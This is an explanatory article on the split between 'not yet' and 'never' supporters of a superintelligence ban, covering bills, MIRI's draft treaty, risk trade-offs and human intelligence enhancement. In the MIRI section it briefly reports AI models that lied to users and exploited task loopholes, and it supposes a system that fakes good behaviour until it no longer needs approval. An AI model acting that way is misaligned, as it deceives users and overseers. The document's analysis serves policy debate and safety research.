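# "Not yet" or "never": the disagreement among people who want superintelligence banned

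## What is being restricted, and what "not yet" and "never" mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies say they intend to. A growing number of scientists, politicians, clergy and campaigners want governments to prohibit it, but they disagree about how long the prohibition should last. Some hold the "not yet" position, that governments should lift the prohibition once stated conditions are met, chiefly that people know how to build superintelligence safely. Others hold the "never" position, that humanity should renounce superintelligence for good.

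As long as no ban exists, people from both camps can sign the same petitions. Their disagreement starts to matter in practice when someone has to write down what a ban covers and what, if anything, ends it.

### The terms

The definition of superintelligence above follows the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 petition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The petition contrasts superintelligence with "innovative AI tools", which it says could improve health and prosperity.

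Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable than superintelligence. It usually means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks, and some groups want the ban to start there. Definitions vary, and the one in *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), is demanding. He reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single human can do. He also divides AGI into three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence). A chess program is extremely competent but has no generality, while the chatbots of early 2025 had generality but needed supervision. Aguirre sees the danger in a system that has all three properties at a high level.

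Tool AI, such as a coding assistant or a data-analysis program, does bounded tasks under human direction. It lacks that combination, and both camps would generally allow it.

Legislators have not settled on the petition's definition. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, and AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. "Most fields" is a lower bar than the petition's "essentially all tasks". The part about dangerous actions has no intelligence threshold, so it might cover a fairly narrow system with one very dangerous capability. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Bernie Sanders’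 ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), objected that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, and that the bill's sponsors say so themselves. If that is right, the bill and the petition both use the word "superintelligence" but would restrict different things.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Aguirre notes that its meaning depends on whose intentions count. An "obedient" system does what its user wants, while a "sovereign" one acts on its own goals, though perhaps for the common good. The distinction matters for any condition that requires AI to be both safe and controllable, because a system could be one without the other. An obedient superintelligence controlled by a tyrant would not be safe, and a benevolent sovereign one might be safe even though nobody controlled it. OpenAI, the company behind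 ChatGPT, has conceded part of this point. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports the company's warning that people could struggle to control even a system built to follow their intentions if it far exceeded their understanding.

In legal terms, a prohibition forbids something, with or without a stated end. A moratorium suspends it and is supposed to end on a set date or when a condition is met. A conditional prohibition forbids it and states, in its own text, the conditions that must be met before anyone may lift the ban. People often confuse these terms. For example, the 2025 petition asks for a "prohibition", but the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported it as a call for a "moratorium".

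### Calls to stop, from 2000 to 2025

The idea of giving up a line of research for fear of where it leads is older than the present AI industry. In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired for "relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He was concerned with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because he feared things that copy themselves. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions, which he saw embodied in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Joy set no date or test for resuming the research. Within months, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible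 oversight were the better response.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter also set a condition with no time limit, that developers should build powerful AI only once "we are confident" that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. The safety protocols that experts were to write during the pause had to ensure that systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter does not say what should happen if the six months end before anyone meets these standards. It lists human cloning and eugenics among the technologies on which society has already "hit pause", and those pauses had no announced end date.

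Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not call for a pause, and signing it committed no one to a particular remedy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which were building the systems in question.

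The *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition has no set time limit and is "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the project has strong public buy-in. The Statement does not forbid stronger models that fall short of superintelligence, whereas the 2023 letter would have stopped the next round of training at once because it covered any model more powerful than GPT-4.

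By late 2026, developers were treating superintelligence as something to plan for. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to work on safety and security, Anews reports. On 30 November, its leaders proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*). By then, bills to ban superintelligence had appeared in both the United States and the United Kingdom (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*), so the people drafting them had to decide how long a ban would last.

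### Two test questions

Slogans are a poor guide to who belongs to which camp. Two questions sort people better:

1. *Desirability.* Suppose somebody showed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable. Should humans then build it?
2. *Provability.* Can anybody ever show that?

| Desirability | Provability | Position | What would end the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "Not yet" | Meeting the conditions |
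| Yes | No | "Never", on grounds of risk | Nothing, unless the judgement about provability turns out to be wrong |
| No | Either | "Never", on principle | Nothing that safety research could find |

A person counts as a "yes" on desirability, even without enthusiasm, if they think humanity may choose to build a safe superintelligence after a proper public decision. Some variants of "not yet" add further conditions, such as enhancement first, the view that humans should raise their own intelligence before anyone attempts superintelligence.

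Opposing superintelligence on principle is similar to opposing human reproductive cloning. Many opponents of cloning would still object if it became perfectly safe for mother and child, because they object to what it does to human worth. A ban based on this kind of objection is a dignity-based ban. Arguments against superintelligence from religion, or from the power it would confer, can work in the same way. Showing that the machine obeys its operators does not answer them, and may even make the worry about power worse.

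People who say "not yet" and people who say "never", whether because of risk or on principle, can all vote for the same ban until someone finds an accepted way to control superintelligence. Suppose a research group publishes a method in 2040, and after years of hostile scrutiny almost every expert accepts it. A "not yet" supporter would now want to lift the ban, assuming the public agreed. Someone who had said "never" because of risk would have to find a flaw in the method or admit a mistake. Someone who had said "never" on principle could accept that the method works and still oppose building superintelligence.

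### Conditions that nobody can meet

The middle row of the table shows why it is hard to infer a person's position from the text of a ban they support. A conditional ban ends when its conditions are met, so if they can never be met, the ban is permanent, even if its drafters hoped it would end. Someone who is certain that nobody can make superintelligence safe can therefore support "prohibited until safe" and expect the ban to last forever.

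DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for debaters, applies this reasoning to the 2025 Statement. It argues that neither of the two conditions can be cleanly met, so the text "functionally encodes a permanent ban", and the dispute would eventually become one about whether superintelligence is good or bad for humanity. This conclusion is a little too strong, because vague conditions can shorten a ban as well as lengthen it. A government that badly wanted to build superintelligence could claim to have met them by citing a sympathetic panel of scientists and one favourable poll. How long such a ban lasts depends heavily on who decides whether its conditions are met.

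Dean Ball, of the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, raises a sharper objection, reported by the Marketing AI Institute. He asks how anyone can prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. If the evidence can only come from a running superintelligence, which the ban forbids, then the condition for lifting the ban can never be met. One possible answer is that the Statement calls for a consensus that development *will be* safe, which is a forecast. Engineers make forecasts about bridges before building them, using theory and tests on smaller structures. Whether safety can be proved this way for superintelligence depends on whether tests on weaker AI systems reveal enough about a much stronger one, which is an open question.

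Safety conditions have worked like bans before. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American licensing body that began work in 1975. By his account, it prevented the construction of any nuclear plant in the country until 2023, and there was no major accident. Both claims are overstated, since reactors with older permits kept opening for years and a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. Cost was also a major reason so few plants were started. Still, new projects very nearly stopped for decades under rules that did not explicitly ban them.

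A condition can also be so easy to meet that meeting it shows little about safety. The Sanders–Casar bill contains a pause as well as a ban. As The Standard describes it, the pause would cover advanced systems, generally those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established its safety rules. Alexander had listed a pause of this type among the options three years earlier. An administration in a hurry could meet the condition by hiring staff and issuing regulations, without anybody learning whether superintelligence can be controlled. A hostile administration could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

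The bill's ban on superintelligence has no such exit, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes it as permanent. But a permanent statute lasts only until the legislature repeals it. Al Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that reversing the ban would take another act of Congress. That is a real obstacle, but a much smaller one than "never" suggests. A ban that lifts only when an unreachable condition is met could easily last longer.

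### People who have said both

Some of the best-known advocates, including Aguirre, do not fit neatly into one row of the table. In his subtitle, he asks humanity to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence, and he calls superhuman general-purpose AI of the kind now under development inherently uncontrollable, which sounds like "never". Yet he also writes that "we may eventually choose" to develop more powerful and more sovereign systems, once humanity has the scientific understanding and the governance to do it safely. These passages are consistent if he wants to stop the present kind of AI and the present race but leave the choice open to a later generation. On that reading he belongs with "not yet", though the wait could be very long.

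Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, holds a "never" position based on risk. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* introduces him as someone who puts the chance of disaster from AGI at almost 100%, and who wrote a book whose title describes AI as unexplainable, unpredictable and uncontrollable. An automated summary of the same interview on Summify says he recommended a pause or a significant slowdown until safety mechanisms prove effective. If the summary is accurate, the two positions can still be consistent, because someone can ask for a pause until such mechanisms arrive while expecting that they never will.

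Even Joy hedged, writing that the coming powers would trouble him far less if humanity had gained more collective wisdom over the past few thousand years. This is a condition of sorts, but nobody could write it into a treaty.

Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence with no stated end, but his argument for it supports "not yet" at least as well as "never". *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that, in a Senate speech in early December 2026, Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced and that AI might proceed safely, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". This argument rests on uncertainty, so it would weaken if the uncertainty shrank.

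Some people who don't want a ban also use the word "never". OpenAI's leaders wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. They were stating a preference between two outcomes, and in the same post they called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

The signers of the 2025 Statement did not have to answer either question. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave his reading of the text in his title, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The Future of Life Institute's press release for the launch, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, quotes one signer who called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and saw no need to reach for it. Many others have presumably not made up their minds about provability, which is reasonable on a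 question that divides specialists. They can support a conditional ban without knowing whether its conditions will ever be met.

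## The case for a ban that lasts until superintelligence can be made safe

Some of the people most afraid of superintelligence also hope that somebody will build it one day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it would lead to human extinction. Their thesis is narrower than the title suggests. As quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty also from MIRI, it covers systems built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. If techniques and understanding changed enough, the thesis would no longer apply, and neither would this case for a ban.

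### Why nobody should build it now

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and when it goes wrong they can look for the faulty line. Developers of modern AI instead write a training process that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, often hundreds of billions of them, until the network's outputs score well. In *Resources for Chapter 2*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted".

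Scher and colleagues conclude that developers cannot give a system a particular goal by editing the numbers, because nobody knows which ones to change. They also conclude that developers cannot reliably tell from the numbers why a system made a choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. Developers therefore have to rely on tests of behaviour, which can mislead. A system that aims for people to flourish and one that seeks their approval might give identical answers in every test, and differ only once the second no longer needs approval. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, similarly said in Clearer Thinking's interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that much safety work papers over the faults developers can see, and that they cannot look inside the model to check whether the underlying problem has gone.

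As evidence, Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers had not solved by late 2025. Users could still prompt models to produce material that developers had tried to block. Models exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users. These failures show that developers cannot reliably make models follow even modest rules, but they don't show that a much smarter system would have lethal goals. Bourgon defends the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence can in principle go with any goal. He uses it only to answer people who expect smarter machines to be kinder, and he denies that it proves AI will end up with goals indifferent to people.

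The second premise is that a failure at this level cannot be undone. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it, which requires people to survive the failures. Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into Before, when people can still stop a misbehaving system, and After, when they can't. A method for controlling superintelligence can only be tested Before, but it has to work the first time anyone relies on it After. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at capability levels where recovery is no longer possible. If that is right, a long run of successes with weaker systems could leave those problems unsolved.

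Critics think the book's claims are much too confident. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that Peter Wildeford, who is optimistic about superintelligence, found its central claims overconfident and warned about the downsides of shutting AI development down, but still thought the book a much-needed dose of paranoia. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) titled their critique *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They published it on the website of Mechanize, and they say critics accuse the company's work of endangering the world, so they have a stake in whether the book is right.

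The charge of unfalsifiability is especially awkward for the "not yet" position because it brings back Dean Ball's question of how anyone could show that superintelligence is safe without first building it. Defenders of the position have to name evidence that would change their minds. Bourgon suggests a "radically better understanding" of how AI systems work. That is vague, but researchers could make progress on it without building a superintelligence.

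The case for a temporary ban also doesn't require near-certainty of catastrophe. Bourgon says his estimate of the chance that things go very badly varies from day to day between about 25% and 75%, and that all of these numbers are unacceptably high. He wouldn't board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. Scher and colleagues base the case for their treaty on a 10% chance of extinction. They say accepting such a risk would be wholly inconsistent with how governments treat other dangers, such as nuclear accidents. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. The survey can't establish that the risk is 10%, but it does show that concern about a risk of that size isn't limited to a few campaigners.

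The argument is moral as well as numerical. Yudkowsky and Soares accept many dangerous technologies, and in *Are you anti-technology?*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they endorse nuclear energy and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They even think London was right to burn coal to industrialise, despite the lung cancer. They object to AI because a developer of superintelligence stakes the life of everyone on Earth. Nobody can accept that risk for the whole species in the way that an informed customer can accept a risk to herself.

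### Why the ban should end

People who hold this position think a permanent ban would give up enormous benefits. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that an aligned superintelligence would be the "single greatest thing that humanity could do for our future flourishing". He argues that almost all the great improvements in human welfare came from people applying intelligence to problems, so a machine that did this far better could bring many more. He regards the slowing of nuclear power as a tragedy because, in his view, the risks did not justify giving up such a large benefit, and he wants to avoid restraining AI too much in the same way.

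Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, also in the supplement, that such a regime can't last forever and shouldn't.

Supporters of a temporary ban think no ban could last forever, because researchers would eventually find ways to build AI with much less computation, or somebody would get around the ban. The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and leave runs below 10²² unmonitored. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without inspectors noticing. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Even so, Bourgon doubts that such an agreement could work for 50 years. He calls it a "stopgap"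 that might work for 10 or 20, and notes that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that far more efficient AI is possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the ban shouldn't last forever, because holding humanity at its present level would probably take draconian control over what people think and do. They would consider holding humanity there a poor choice even without such control, because they want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

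Only the second reason, about the kind of future worth having, separates the two camps. The first, that someone will eventually break the ban, is no argument for giving it an end date. People break laws against murder too, and nobody proposes that those laws expire. Someone who says "never" could accept the prediction, still ask for a permanent ban, and be grateful for however many decades it held. The prediction does affect what people should do during the ban, because a wait that achieves nothing only postpones the disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time mainly to let biotechnology produce much smarter researchers.

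Yoshua Bengio would use the time during a ban to design a different kind of AI. In the Future of Life Institute's press release for the 2025 Statement, he said that advanced AI could solve major global problems, and that safe progress toward superintelligence requires working out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or malicious use. A merely obedient machine would not meet that standard. Bengio also wants the public to have a much stronger say. He describes these steps as the way to advance safely toward superintelligence, so the prohibition he supports is temporary.

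Mowshowitz signed the Statement because he thinks superintelligence built now would probably kill everyone. He would allow it once there is very little risk that everyone dies or that humans survive but lose control over the future. He says the risk need not be zero, because not building superintelligence also has big downsides.

Research that could justify lifting a ban might also make the ban easier to break. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that studying existing models might one day let people craft AI instead of growing it. But they expect that people would reach a partial understanding long before a full one, and that it would let them build much more efficient AI but not align it. AI companies hope to get through this stage quickly by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that systems clever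 enough to solve it would already be dangerous if misaligned. They concede that the plan might work, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

### How safe is safe enough

These advocates agree that the ban should end when superintelligence is safe, but they mean different things by "safe".

Bengio's "fundamentally incapable" standard is close to a demand for proof. A low estimate of risk would not meet it, because the guarantee has to come from the system's design. In an online argument about the Statement, a participant named Simeon maintained that developers can prove safety before building. Mowshowitz, who reported the exchange, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks people handle it as they handle most things, by reducing the risk until it is acceptable.

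The Statement asks for broad scientific consensus, but experts can agree on something false. Scher and colleagues try to tie the consensus to results. Their suggested conditions include an alignment field with a years-long track record of solving the problems it sets out to solve, and established agreement that its methods work on superintelligence. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. A track record is better evidence than agreement alone, but researchers would have to establish it on weaker systems, and by MIRI's own argument, success with those might not carry over to superintelligence.

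Bourgon and Mowshowitz think in terms of how much risk is acceptable. Bourgon says that for human civilisation "anything approaching double-digit probabilities is just unacceptable". A government could use that standard to decide when to refuse, but not to decide whether a risk of 3% or 0.1% would be acceptable. Mowshowitz's "very low" sounds stricter but is no more exact.

Four supporters of the same temporary ban could disagree about whether to allow a particular design if, in 2045, every qualified expert agreed that it carried a 2% risk of extinction. It's unclear whether the design would pass the Statement's test, because the experts would agree on the risk but somebody would still have to decide whether 2% counts as "safely". The design would fail Bengio's test. Bourgon's remark doesn't rule it out. Mowshowitz would probably oppose building it, though his wording doesn't settle the question.

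### What waiting costs

One way to set an acceptable level of risk is to compare building superintelligence with the alternatives. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the future is worth 100 points if nobody ever builds superintelligence, 0 if everyone dies, and 200 with a safe superintelligence, or 1,000 by an optimist's estimate. Suppose also that twenty years of research would cut the risk that building it kills everyone to 1%, but that there is a 2% chance of something else, such as an engineered pandemic, killing everyone during those years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction at which building today would still have the better average result.

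| Alternative to building today | Safe superintelligence worth 200 | Safe superintelligence worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never build it | 50% | 90% |
| Wait 20 years, with a 2% chance of another catastrophe | 3% | 3% |
| Wait 20 years, with a 10% chance of another catastrophe | 11% | 11% |
| Wait 20 years, with a 2% chance of another catastrophe and even odds that the ban never lifts | 27% | 47% |

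When the alternative is "never", building today is the better choice if (1 − risk) × 200 is more than 100, so the limit is a 50% risk. A larger benefit raises the limit to 90%. When the alternative is to wait, people still get the benefit with a probability of 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%, so building today only makes sense if the risk is below about 3%. The size of the benefit doesn't affect this limit, because waiting only postpones the benefit. The best thing about the "not yet" position is that someone can refuse to hurry precisely because they believe superintelligence would be wonderful.

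The bottom row shows the case where the ban might never be lifted. Part of the benefit of superintelligence could then be lost, so someone who cares only about the average outcome would accept much more risk today. Supporters of a temporary ban therefore have a reason to make it credible that the ban will end. The example also leaves out people who will die within the 20 years. For them, waiting is the same as "never", unless they care about those who outlive them.

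McAleese (2022) describes the same trade-off in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* Delay gives researchers more time for alignment, but it also prolongs exposure to dangers that a superintelligence could reduce, such as synthetic biology. Delay lowers the total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with all other risks combined, and otherwise raises it. He warns that a war or a build-up of unused computing power could make AI more dangerous. The argument for waiting therefore depends on the fall to 1% in the example, which is an assumption about how people use the time.

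Averages also assume that people will trade survival for abundance at a fixed rate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates the extinction risk at which a planner acting for society would be indifferent between having transformative AI and doing without it. In one scenario, where the danger grows as AI makes people richer, the planner faces a real trade-off only if a measure of risk aversion is around one or lower. Presumably, above that level, extra consumption loses value so fast that growth cannot make up for a chance of extinction. Faster growth makes building more attractive only when risk aversion is low. Many people would refuse the gamble in the top row of the table at a risk far below 50%, and on this analysis they need not be confused.

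### Who decides that the bar has been met

Someone has to declare the condition met, and the 2025 Statement doesn't say who. Under MIRI's draft treaty, an Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could amend it by consensus. Other countries could recommend amendments, which the Council could ignore. The agreement would have unlimited duration, and the accompanying discussion gives conditions for ending it but leaves the details open. So in practice the ban would end when Washington and Beijing agreed to end it, without a vote by scientists or the public.

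Because each government has a veto, neither could lower the bar alone. But both might want to lower it if their companies were promising growth or cures, and then neither would use its veto. The governments could also weaken the ban without ending it. A technical body under the Council could exempt activities that its director considers safe, even above the 10²⁴ limit, unless a Council member objected. A company that failed to get the ban lifted could apply for one exemption after another.

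There is already some evidence of how competition affects judgement. Bourgon recalls Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, saying that he would like to go more slowly and that a pause might even be justified, but that stopping alone would not help because his rivals would race on. Someone in that position has a strong incentive to read ambiguous safety results generously. Governments have a similar problem, as Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may one day weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If, for illustration, a president believes there is a 20% chance of a secret project abroad and a 50% chance that such a project would kill everyone, the combined risk is 10%. A domestic project with a 9% risk then begins to look prudent, because it is being judged on whether it is safer than the other side's project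 rather than on whether it is safe.

Supporters of a temporary ban can reply that a permanent one wouldn't remove this pressure, since governments can repeal it or withdraw from it. This is a fair but partial answer. A company can claim that it has met the conditions of a conditional ban and is entitled to proceed, but to get past a permanent ban it has to persuade people to give up a principle, which is probably harder.

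They can also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to build. If the judges wrongly refuse, they can reconsider the following year, but nobody can correct a wrong approval. That is a reason to require several independent bodies to agree, keep developers off all of them, and treat a split decision as a refusal. The treaty's vetoes and withdrawal rules go some way towards this. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and either hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, it would still face the threat of sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military attack. So no government could announce that the bar had been met and carry on with its data centres intact.

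Inspection matters as much as the voting rules. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that better verification would allow more kinds of AI work to continue during a halt. Verification would also weaken the president's excuse. If inspectors could cut the estimated chance of a secret foreign project from 20% to 2%, the danger from abroad would fall from 10% to 1%, and a domestic project with a 9% risk would look reckless again.

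## The case for enhancing human intelligence first

A conditional ban needs judges who can tell a correct solution to alignment from a plausible but wrong one. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone alive can do this reliably. They propose stopping AI development, using biotechnology to make some people much more intelligent, and letting those people work out whether and how to build superintelligence.

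### Why smarter people might succeed

In *Why would making humans smarter help*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that alignment doesn't look unsolvable to them. They worry that researchers with present human intelligence can feel sure they have a solution when they don't, and compare them to alchemists who were convinced they were close to turning lead into gold. Chemistry could still develop after the alchemists' mistakes, but researchers might not get a second try at alignment.

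They take Einstein as evidence that people can do better. He worked out general relativity by thinking hard about a small amount of evidence, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. They suggest that people a step or two smarter than Einstein might catch themselves rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. Such people would still make mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident.

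Yudkowsky and Soares trust enhanced humans more than AI because humans come "pre-aligned", with the same kind of brain and basic social motives as everyone else. Enhanced researchers would only need to become clever enough to design a superintelligence, so nobody would have to keep a human mind stable while expanding it a millionfold.

They call the plan very uncertain and want humanity to pursue other options too. They also say it can't work while AI development continues, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades and couldn't win a race against the AI companies.

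Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, goes further and calls it the only way forward for humanity in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He wants there to be many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average. On the usual IQ scale, with 15 points to a standard deviation, that would be a score of 205, which about one person in a trillion would reach if scores followed a bell curve.

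His later essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), adds a reason that doesn't depend on solving alignment. People want advanced AI for cures, technology and material comfort. If millions of human geniuses were already supplying these, people would have less reason to risk building it. Someone who never wants superintelligence could accept this argument too, though some who accept it would object to enhancing human intelligence.

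### What embryo selection can deliver

Embryo selection is the only proposed method that parents can already use. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), reads their DNA and gives each a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

The expected gain in IQ points is

E(n) × √(R²/2) × 15

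E(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains in the population. The formula halves R² because siblings vary genetically about half as much as the population. The last factor converts standard deviations into IQ points.

For ten embryos, E(n) is 1.54. If the score explains 10% of the variation, the expected gain is 1.54 × √(0.10/2) × 15, or about 5 points. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

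| Variation explained by the score | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 20 embryos | 1,000 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 10.9 |
| 16.4% | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 | 11.4 | 19.7 |

Published estimates fall in the same range. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, put the average gain at about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulated 100,000 families choosing among ten embryos and found a gain of 6 points with a score that explained 14% of the variation in intelligence, which the essay treats as the ceiling. For comparison, one person's result typically changes by 8 points between two IQ tests taken a month apart. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern Branwen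 calculated a higher ceiling. He found that common genetic variants could explain at least 33% of the variation, which would give a gain of 9 points from ten embryos.

Scores have improved since then. The best score considered in *Science fictions* explained 4.9% of the variation, while *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, a 2025 preprint, reports one that explains 16.4% among participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. The new score belongs to a commercial product, so independent checks matter. How well it works among siblings matters even more, because parents choose between embryos that would be siblings. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores picked up on genes that were merely common in well-off families. Such a score can predict who does well in the population without helping parents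 choose between their own embryos. The preprint tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings and reports a substantial improvement among them too.

Even a perfect score would give less than the table suggests, because many embryos don't lead to a birth. If half of ten embryos would fail, parents are effectively choosing among about five, and the 5-point gain drops to about 4. Few couples have ten healthy embryos. Doctors are also cautious about this kind of screening. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* advises against using polygenic screening alone to choose embryos in routine care, though it looked at breast cancer scores rather than IQ.

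A gain of 5 points could still matter if nearly everyone used the method. If scores follow a bell curve, raising the average from 100 to 105 would almost triple the share of people above 145, from about 0.13% to 0.38%. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom expected "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years. More scientists might help with many problems, but ordinary embryo selection can't produce people smarter than Einstein. Even the best of 1,000 embryos, chosen with a genetic score as accurate as Branwen estimated, would gain about 20 points, while Benson-Tilsen's goal is 105 points above the average.

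### Stronger methods

For larger gains, researchers would have to repeat the selection. In iterated embryo selection, they would take cells from the best embryos, grow eggs and sperm from them in the laboratory, and combine these into new embryos to choose from again. This could fit in several generations of selection before anyone was born. If each round added 5 points, ten rounds would add 50, though later rounds would probably add less as the embryos became more alike.

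Benson-Tilsen reaches a similar figure. A score that explains 12% of the variation in IQ has a correlation of about one third with it, so raising the score by ten standard deviations should raise IQ by more than three, or about 50 points. He thinks a related method, which selects among egg and sperm cells, could do this in a few months for roughly $100,000, if scientists learn to make the necessary cells.

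But 50 points would give a child of average parents an IQ of 150, a level that about one person in 2,300 already reaches or exceeds if IQ follows a bell curve. Reaching 205 from an average starting point would take about 20 standard deviations of selection with the same score, or fewer with exceptional parents or better scores. Nobody has ever lived with a genome that far from the average, so nobody knows whether the small effects would keep adding up.

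Repeated selection would also magnify any error in the score. Genetic variants can affect a child directly or through the parents who also carry them. *Science fictions* describes UK Biobank data in which these two effects on cognitive ability had a correlation of about −0.59. The researchers couldn't fully explain this as a statistical artefact. Until somebody does, it's risky to assume that a higher score always means a cleverer child.

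Gene editing could replace some of the selection. Researchers would change many genetic variants in a stem cell and then grow a child from it, though many countries ban heritable editing. Benson-Tilsen thinks researchers largely know how to choose the variants and can probably manage the editing. The main obstacle for both editing and iterated selection is the cell's epigenetic state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Scientists don't fully know which state leads to healthy development or how to produce it, and an error could harm the child for life.

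Editing the brains of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But it would raise intelligence less, since many genes have already had their effect by adulthood and many cells would never receive the edits. Benson-Tilsen optimistically puts the maximum gain at two or three standard deviations. Delivering the editing tools to the brain is difficult, and the tools can damage DNA.

He is sceptical of brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain to a machine through electrodes. Programmers don't know how to write code that would make a brain better at solving deep problems. He sees more promise in using electrodes to connect distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people. When he wrote in 2024, implants offered fewer than 10,000 connections, and their electrodes killed more neurons than they recorded. He guessed that linking parts of one brain would need more than a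 million connections to have a major effect. Linking two people might need about a hundredth as many, but it's unclear whether that would make either of them a better philosopher.

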